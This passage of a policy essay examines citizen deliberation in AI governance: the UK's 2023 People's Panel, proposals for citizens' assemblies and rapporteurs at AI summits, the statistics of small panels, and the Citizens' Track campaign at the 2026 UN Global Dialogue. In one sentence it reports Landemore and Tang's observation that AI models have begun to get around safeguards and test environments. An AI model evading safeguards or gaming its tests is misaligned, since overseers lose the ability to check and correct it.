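In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, take almost the opposite view of docking. They want a citizens' assembly that is independent of both national governments and AI companies. Their starting point is that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for slower development, yet no company or country wants to slow down alone.

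They compare this to the stag hunt, a problem from game theory. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays in position, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. In an invented example, a share of the stag is worth 10, a hare is worth 4, and catching nothing is worth 0. A hunter should then stay only if the chance that all the others will stay is above 40%. With nine others who are each 90% reliable, that chance is about 39%, so the hunter should leave for the hare. If each is 95% reliable, it rises to 63% and the hunter should stay. A modest increase in confidence can therefore change everyone's best choice.

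Landemore and Tang argue that this confidence requires verification and a witness all sides believe. Evaluators hired by the AI companies, who apply the companies' own thresholds, would not convince a rival government. By the same reasoning, neither would a panel that the host government invited into a summit. But an independent assembly also loses its link to those in power. Verhulst (2024) objects that no global public authority has the enforcement powers to act on such an assembly's conclusions, and prefers local and regional assemblies and ones tied to EU policy.

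The most basic objection to the People's Panel model is that it relies on the wrong kind of public. Farrell and Han (2025), in *AI and Democratic Publics*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that democracy is a continuing contest between organised groups. The losers accept defeat because they expect another chance, and they learn to bargain through repeated dealings. A panel chosen by lottery treats its members as disinterested individuals, disbands afterwards, and has no supporters to mobilise if a minister ignores it.

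One of Farrell and Han's examples is the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys to transplant patients in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but then had to share it with patients and donor families, who wanted different things. The groups took a decade to reach a compromise that most of them could accept. Farrell and Han value this process because the people involved had a stake in the result and had to keep dealing with one another.

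Farrell and Han admit that they overstate the contrast, and that occasional deliberation can supplement political competition. Connected by Data only partly fits their criticism, since Tennison and Davies want unions, school governing boards and patient associations to lead local discussions of AI, and the open letter came from the kind of organised public that Farrell and Han prefer. The disagreement matters most when places at a summit are scarce. If there were ten to spare, Farrell and Han's argument would support giving them to unions and patient groups.

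### The 2024 design for a deliberative review

In 2024 Connected by Data developed a plan that would bring citizens closer to the summit than the People's Panel had been. Davies, in *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, sets out several options for involving citizens around the world, based on interviews and workshops held that summer. The deliberative review has three stages:

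1. Panels of citizens in different regions deliberate on the issues.
2. Citizen rapporteurs attend the summit, follow the discussions and report back.
3. A review report then gives the citizens' assessment of the summit.

Each stage addresses a limitation of the 2023 exercise. Regional panels would draw people from several countries to judge an international meeting, instead of from just one. Rapporteurs would see discussions that the People's Panel knew only from a livestream and other people's accounts. A later report would allow more time for writing recommendations than the single morning the panel had. It would come too late to change that summit's declaration, but it could influence the next summit in the series.

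The link between such panels and the summit is still loose. In its lessons from the People's Panel, Connected by Data conceded that reviews of this kind, unlike standing assemblies, may not make members of the public decision-makers, but it expected them to provide perspectives that influence policymakers. It also acknowledged the cost of a review, which it considered small compared with the cost of the event itself. That comparison was based on a panel whose members all lived in England, and panels in several regions would add travel, translation and more facilitators.

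The design has other weak points. A host could admit rapporteurs to the speeches but keep them out of the negotiations. Confidentiality would also be a problem, because a rapporteur's job is to tell the other citizens what happened, and Clifford declined to tell MPs what individuals had said in closed sessions. A workable compromise might let rapporteurs report the arguments without naming the speakers, but governments would have to agree to it beforehand.

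### Competence, representativeness, speed and influence

The two sides disagree first about what citizens are competent to judge. Clifford thought even AI companies lacked the knowledge to test for the worst cyber and biological threats, so a panel chosen by lottery plainly couldn't. Connected by Data claims only that the panel's members could offer informed views on governance after about six hours of discussion. The hard cases involve both technical and governance questions. Clifford named open-source models, which developers release for anyone to use and modify, as one of the hardest issues at the summit. It takes expertise to estimate how easily criminals could misuse such a model, but not to decide how much of that risk to accept in return for less dependence on a few American companies.

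Representativeness is difficult for Connected by Data because its moral argument is about the people affected by AI, while a lottery selects a cross-section of everyone. If 5% of the population had lost work to an algorithm, a random panel of 11 would include none of them 57% of the time. Organisers could set a target for that group, but they would have to know in advance which groups mattered. Unions and patient associations bring in affected people directly, but are less likely to bring in people who don't belong to an organisation.

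Supporters of deliberation contradict one another on speed. Connected by Data put the People's Panel together in six weeks and doesn't think public engagement is necessarily too slow for AI. Clifford had joined the department about ten weeks before he gave evidence, so a panel could have fitted into the official preparations. DemocracyNext suggests that deliberation may be a way to intentionally slow decisions just enough to make them legitimate. That is a reasonable aim, but it would not appeal to a government that thinks it has only months to act. Farrell and Han's kidney example took ten years.

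The last disagreement is about citizens' influence. The panel wanted citizens to share in decisions on AI in the UK, the 2024 design offers them a voice at summits, and Landemore and Tang want a body whose authority comes from being outside the summits. A summit may have less power to share than any of them would like. Clifford told MPs that the Bletchley Declaration was not a treaty and created no formal obligations, and that the companies could in theory walk away from the testing agreement. Citizens at a summit could influence the agenda and the wording of statements, but they would still depend on governments to turn either into law.

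## What the panel showed and what came of it

### What the members learned

The panel left its fullest record on competence. Davies reported on the Wednesday that a first encounter with AI tools could make people more afraid, but that learning more put their fears in context. A facilitator summed it up: "Understanding the limits seems to help us be more hopeful." Members' views changed in different ways. One was still undecided, with different hopes and concerns from before, and another had stopped hoping that AI would go away and wanted to learn about it.

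Some of the members' judgements also became more specific. One thought that the main benefit of medical AI was saving time. Another said that a use of AI might be good in the public sector but dangerous in the private sector. The member did not need to know how the software works to reach this view about who should control a technology, which fits Connected by Data's claim that citizens can judge questions of governance.

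The finding about hope is less secure because it depended partly on the software of November 2023. The ChatGPT that the members tried had no current information, whereas today's chatbots can search the web. Davies used a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software on request, to help build a website in 2026. He wrote in Connected by Data's *tim weeknotes* (2026) that it took him from idea to prototype in minutes instead of hours or days. Landemore and Tang note that AI models have begun to find ways around safeguards and test environments. A panel that spent a morning with a current system would still catch it making mistakes, but might well leave more impressed and more worried.

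Most of the evidence on the members' competence comes from people who ran the panel or sat on it. Margaret Colling, a member, told a conference covered by Computer Weekly that she would never have expected to have "any cohesive opinions" on such a technical subject. Another member, Janet, recalled in a discussion written up by Connected by Data that they woke at 3am to write down questions for the next day. When someone suggested that ordinary citizens couldn't understand AI, she answered that they could still ask what its value was and whether society wanted it. These accounts are good evidence that the members worked hard and felt able to contribute, but weaker evidence that their conclusions were sound. A better test would be to ask officials to rate the panel's list and one written by specialists, without telling them which was which.

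Antony Walker of techUK was closer to being an outside judge. Davies reported that Walker told the members that seven recommendations was an impressive result in this field and that they had got down to the most important points. Walker also said that some of the points were already part of the debate. If so, 11 people with little or no background had taken four days to reach positions that professionals were already discussing. That is evidence of their competence, but it also suggests that they added less that was new.

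### Whom 11 people can represent

A panel of 11 will miss many views held by the public. Suppose 10% of the public wants to keep AI out of schools altogether. Each random draw has a 90% chance of picking someone who doesn't hold that view, so the chance that all 11 draws miss it is 0.9 to the power of 11, or about 31%. With 60 draws, it falls to about 0.2%.

Even the majority view on a small panel can differ from the public's. If 60% of the public supported a proposal, its supporters would be outnumbered about a quarter of the time on a randomly drawn panel of 11, but less than 5% of the time on a panel of 60. A show of hands among 11 people therefore shouldn't be read as a poll.

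The Sortition Foundation set targets for age, familiarity with AI and other traits, so the People's Panel was not a simple random draw. Such targets guarantee a mix of those traits, but they make the mix of opinions more representative only to the extent that opinions correlate with the traits. If the 10% who want AI out of schools were all over 65, and over-65s made up a fifth of the population, half of over-65s would hold that view. A panel with two places for over-65s would still have a 25% chance of including no one who held it. That is only a little better than the 31% chance with a simple random draw, even though the assumed link between age and opinion is extremely strong. Stratification can't do much more with so few places.

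The people on the foundation's opt-in list may also not think like the rest of the public. If 10% of the public wanted AI out of schools but only 5% of the list did, the chance that a panel of 11 would include none of them would rise to 57%. A bigger panel would be more likely to include at least one, but on average it would still have half as many as it should.

Belgium's citizens' panel on AI, held during the country's presidency of the EU Council in 2024, did better on both counts. Connected by Data mentioned it that spring as a reason for optimism about public participation. The organisers sent 16,200 letters to fill 60 places, or 270 for each place. A letter can reach someone who would never join a mailing list about deliberation. Recipients still had to reply and find the time, so the Belgian panel also depended on volunteers, but it started from a much wider pool.

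A small panel is better for finding reasons and concerns than for measuring how many people share them. Surveys can sometimes measure that. The People's Panel wanted binding law on AI. Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, cites a British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 62% of people wanted AI legislation in 2023 and 72% in 2025. On that question, at least, the panel agreed with the majority. The survey can't show what respondents would have thought after hearing four days of evidence.

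### Six weeks, at an unstated price

Henrietta Hopkins, who ran the discussions, had worried that six weeks was too short to design and deliver the deliberation properly. In the Connected by Data write-up, she thought the speed had created momentum and the intensity of the week had built trust among the members. She said she had stuck firmly to the principles of deliberation and was trying to bring "lightning deliberation" into her other work. Her early doubts give this assessment some weight, although she was judging her own project.

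The speed limited the panel's size and depth. Davies describes a Global Citizens' Assembly linked to COP30, the UN climate conference in Brazil, that gave 100 people from around the world more than 40 hours of learning. The People's Panel had about a tenth as many members and relied on a ready-made list of volunteers. A government that recruited by post, as Belgium did, would need longer.

A panel also has to start early enough to affect what a summit publishes, and the People's Panel did not. If officials settle the text of a declaration two weeks before a summit, a panel that needs six weeks of preparation and one week of meetings has to start at least nine weeks before the summit. That is feasible if the host announces the summit early and the organisers involve the panel from the beginning.

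Connected by Data gave no cost for the panel or the AI Fringe, so readers can't check its claim that a review costs little compared with the event. The comparison also depends on the event's budget. A hypothetical £50,000 panel would cost 5% as much as a £1 million conference but half as much as a £100,000 one. A panel without an existing conference would also have to pay for its own speakers and programme.

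### Praise, invitations and policy

The panel received a good deal of praise, though praise is easy to give at a presentation. According to Davies, Walker said the panel was the most important AI event for him to attend that week. Another audience member called the panel's work "an extraordinarily valuable gift".

The panel also got a chapter in the AI Fringe report, alongside chapters from industry, academia and civil society. This brought its findings to people who would not have read the bulletins. The chapter is weak evidence of influence, though, because Connected by Data edited it and Milltown Partners, which published the report, had advised the panel.

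The invitations members received are better evidence, because other organisations had to give them time on their own programmes. According to Connected by Data, Janet and another member, Sharif, opened techUK's Digital Ethics Summit in December 2023 and presented the recommendations there. In January, Janet spoke at a school's regional conference on AI in education. Margaret was due to appear at the Alan Turing Institute's AI UK conference in March. The members also kept meeting monthly over Zoom, which the organisers hadn't planned, and discussed how much recent developments in AI were affecting the places where they lived.

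This partly fulfilled the recommendation to keep the People's Panel going, but the staff time came from Connected by Data rather than the government. Connected by Data had committed to this only until the end of March 2024 and was looking for sponsors.

Three members probably went on to a longer role advising a research programme. Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI* describes a six-person advisory panel that the organisation ran for a programme of the same name from mid-2024 to March 2025. The recruiters wanted people with experience of public engagement on AI, and three of the advisers' first names (Margaret, Sharif and Adam) match those of People's Panel members. The advisers commented on survey questions, pointed out communities that the planned research would miss, and later reviewed how their advice had shaped the results.

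In November 2024 that panel held a special session with officials from DSIT, the ministry that had organised the summit, on designs for a "Digital Centre of Government". The designs were still at an early stage, when advice is most useful, but they concerned the government's own use of digital technology, not frontier AI or the seven recommendations.

There is much less evidence of policy change. In March 2024, Connected by Data still listed getting policymakers to take the recommendations seriously as a future challenge. That same month, Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the AI UK conference that she knew of no consultation process that gave the public meaningful input on matters such as AI, according to Computer Weekly. She thought it would be "very interesting" if there were one. Four months earlier, she had chaired a roundtable at Bletchley Park that recorded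 a need to hear from the public.

Connected by Data's accounts of what followed the panel describe members' appearances in detail but mention no government reply to the recommendations and no policy that changed because of them. The members presented the recommendations the day after the summit ended. The recommendations may have added depth to the public debate about the summit, but they came too late to have "added depth to the discussions of the main Summit", as Davies claims they did in his 2026 submission to the United Nations.

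The same submission describes a project that did change policy, by Davies's account. In 2025 the Department for Education commissioned a public dialogue on generative AI in schools. Teachers used a toolkit to run discussions in their classrooms, and in six weeks the project gathered the views of more than 1,000 students. Many stressed the importance of keeping the relationship between students and teachers, and the department changed its generative AI standards for schools as a result. The project was about as quick as the People's Panel and did not select participants by lottery. The important difference is probably that it was commissioned by a department with the power to act.

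### From Seoul to Geneva

Calls for public participation continued as the summits moved abroad, with uneven results. The next summit was in Seoul, South Korea, in May 2024. In Connected by Data's weeknotes, Davies listed the projects behind the Citizens' Track, and he included nothing from Seoul between the People's Panel in November 2023 and the study of a global citizens' assembly in September 2024.

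The Paris summit of February 2025 was more productive. Davies reports that a coalition of UN agencies, governments, civil-society groups and academics launched there with a plan for a global citizens' dialogue on AI in more than 100 countries. The coalition intends to use deliberative polling, in which organisers survey a sample of the public, let the same people discuss the evidence, and then survey them again. This would solve much of the problem of small numbers, but the dialogue was planned to take place outside the summit, and the plan did not include citizens taking part in a summit itself.

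The Citizens' Track campaign grew out of discussions between researchers and practitioners at the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium (PAIRS), held alongside the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, according to Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance*. Some research there showed the limits of online consultation and the need to reach people through community organisations. More than 50 people joined the kick-off meeting that March, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026). They agreed to prepare a position paper, a collection of evidence and an exhibition for Geneva in July.

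They chose Geneva because the UN was about to hold the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance there. The General Assembly had set up the Dialogue in August 2025 as an annual forum open to all member states. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first meeting on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. That was far more governments than had signed the Bletchley Declaration, though the United States stayed outside or on the margins, according to *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* by Aneja and Gupta (2026) of Digital Futures Lab, a research organisation.

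Aneja and Gupta credit the organisers with consulting widely. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent in more than any other group. But they found it unclear how far the organisers would use the suggestions, and they point out that the Dialogue has no legal authority to turn its discussions into enforceable commitments. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil-society coalitions complained that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented and that organisations had few chances to engage directly with governments. If established organisations struggled to reach the delegates, panels of ordinary citizens would probably find it harder.

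### What the Citizens' Track asked for and received

In the spring, Davies had sent the UN a list of requests on behalf of PAIRS and the Citizens' Track. For the first Dialogue, these included exhibition space and side events for the results of existing public dialogues, speaking slots for people who had taken part in them, and live video links so that citizens elsewhere could question experts and officials. He cited the People's Panel's session with expert witnesses as the model for the video links. For later Dialogues, he asked for a standing arrangement in which a citizens' assembly drawn from many countries would contribute to the agenda beforehand and have time on it. The public would also learn what happened to its input.

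The campaign published its white paper on 6 July, the day the Dialogue opened. In the paper's published summary, the campaign asks leaders of AI governance to create "docking points" for public deliberations in their official meetings. It asks funders to pay for community assemblies and for the institutions that would link them to those meetings, and practitioners to produce good materials for the discussions. An accompanying case book covers more than 80 participatory projects on AI from the previous five years, with over 200,000 participants in more than 95 countries, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). So the argument no longer depends on 11 people in London, although supporters compiled the case book and may well have included more successes than failures.

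The organisers granted the smaller requests. The white paper was launched at a breakfast roundtable, an official side event of the Dialogue, and the Swiss foreign ministry provided part of the seed funding. Switzerland is a useful ally because it is to host the next AI summit, in Geneva in 2027. The case book was displayed at a neighbouring UN event, the AI for Good summit. By contrast, a director of the Association for Progressive Communications, a long-established network of civil-society groups, gave a keynote address in the main programme (APC, 2026). As at Bletchley Park, it was easier to get a place for an organisation than for randomly chosen citizens.

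On 8 July, the day after the Dialogue closed, the campaign held a working session at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters. It was part of a day-long meeting of 180 people, 19 of them representing governments, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). The session ended with a call to create docking points at the next Dialogue and the Geneva summit, so these were still only a proposal. In another session that day, participants concluded that international meetings on AI had not kept their promise to be open about how contributions shape the outcome. Swiss officials told the same session that participation by different groups must be built in from the outset, the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports. This was encouraging for the campaign, but it didn't commit Switzerland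 to anything specific.

On 31 July, the campaign issued recommendations for the next Dialogue, which its website describes as practical steps to support a citizens' track. The Dialogue's co-chairs published their own 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where they saw agreement emerging: AI's promise and its wider effects, the divide between richer and poorer countries, human rights, and cooperation. Cooperation includes "multistakeholder engagement", which is the closest to what the campaign wants. But in UN usage, stakeholders are mostly companies, universities and organised groups, so a host could meet this aim without inviting any citizens chosen by lottery.

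The campaign has moved away from the People's Panel model in its plans. It hopes that hundreds of community assemblies will feed into the next Dialogue, and in September it held workshops to design a toolkit for them. Local groups could run these assemblies without paying for a national lottery to select participants, and could reach people who ignore emails about deliberation. The groups would also choose their own participants, so the combined results might over-represent places with active organisers. Whoever had to condense hundreds of reports into a few pages for diplomats would have a great deal of power over what the public appeared to have said. Davies is considering a common data standard for describing the assemblies and their results, which would at least let others check the summary against the originals.

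Money and time are short. At the end of July, Davies wrote in Connected by Data's weeknotes that the next steps had no dedicated budget. The second Dialogue takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. In October, the president of the General Assembly appointed its new co-chairs, who are from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) expects them to work towards common understandings on priority issues, which the first Dialogue did not have to produce. A citizens' assembly would therefore have more to influence in New York than it would have had in Geneva, if it reports before the diplomats start drafting.
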